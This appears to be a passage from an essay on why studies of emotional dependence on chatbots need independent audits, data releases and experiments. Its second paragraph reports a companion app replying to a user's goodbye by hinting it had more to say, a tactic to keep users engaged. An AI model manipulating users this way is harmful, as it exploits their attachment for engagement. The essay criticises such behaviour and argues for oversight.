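A company that profits from its users' devotion has a reason not to look for dependence. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that OpenAI did not study users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it worked with MIT on the month-long trial.

Ordinary business measures can also reward harmful behaviour without anyone intending it. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, one of the companion's replies to a user's goodbye hinted that it had one more thing to say. A company that tested farewells only for time spent and customers lost would choose that reply.

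Developers sometimes publish unfavorable results. OpenAI's system card shows GPT-5.5 doing worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance, and its joint research with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. According to the MIT Media Lab, an ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which made it harder to hide an unfavorable finding. Still, OpenAI writes the rules for its emotional-reliance tests, selects the conversations and uses language models to grade the replies. Outsiders can't check whether the rules leave out something important.

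University researchers aren't always independent either. A Google research award partly funded *From Reliance to Overreliance*, and one of its researchers sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being. The paper discloses both ties, and its results don't obviously favour either company. The field would be healthier if it didn't depend so heavily on the firms it studies.

Outside audits would help most with product behaviour. An auditor could write its own scripted users, keep the scripts secret and run them on the live app for several weeks with memory switched on. It would repeat the tests after each major update and publish the failures. De Freitas and colleagues' test of six apps shows that outsiders can do a simple version of this without a company's help. Testing long conversations with paid features costs more, so regulators or a levy on developers might have to fund it.

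Dependence is harder for outside researchers to audit because they need to know what happens to real people. Some users donate their chats, but Nguyen and colleagues had only 110 donors, who may differ from other users. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* describes a programme that already lets researchers download usage data, though it is meant for questions about the economy. A similar release on emotional reliance could include monthly counts by age group, the detector's error rates, and how the counts changed after each update.

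Experiments would be even more informative. A developer could randomly vary its break reminders or farewell messages while a university surveyed volunteers and kept their answers from the company. The developer could also tell researchers in confidence about a planned retirement, early enough for them to survey users before the announcement.
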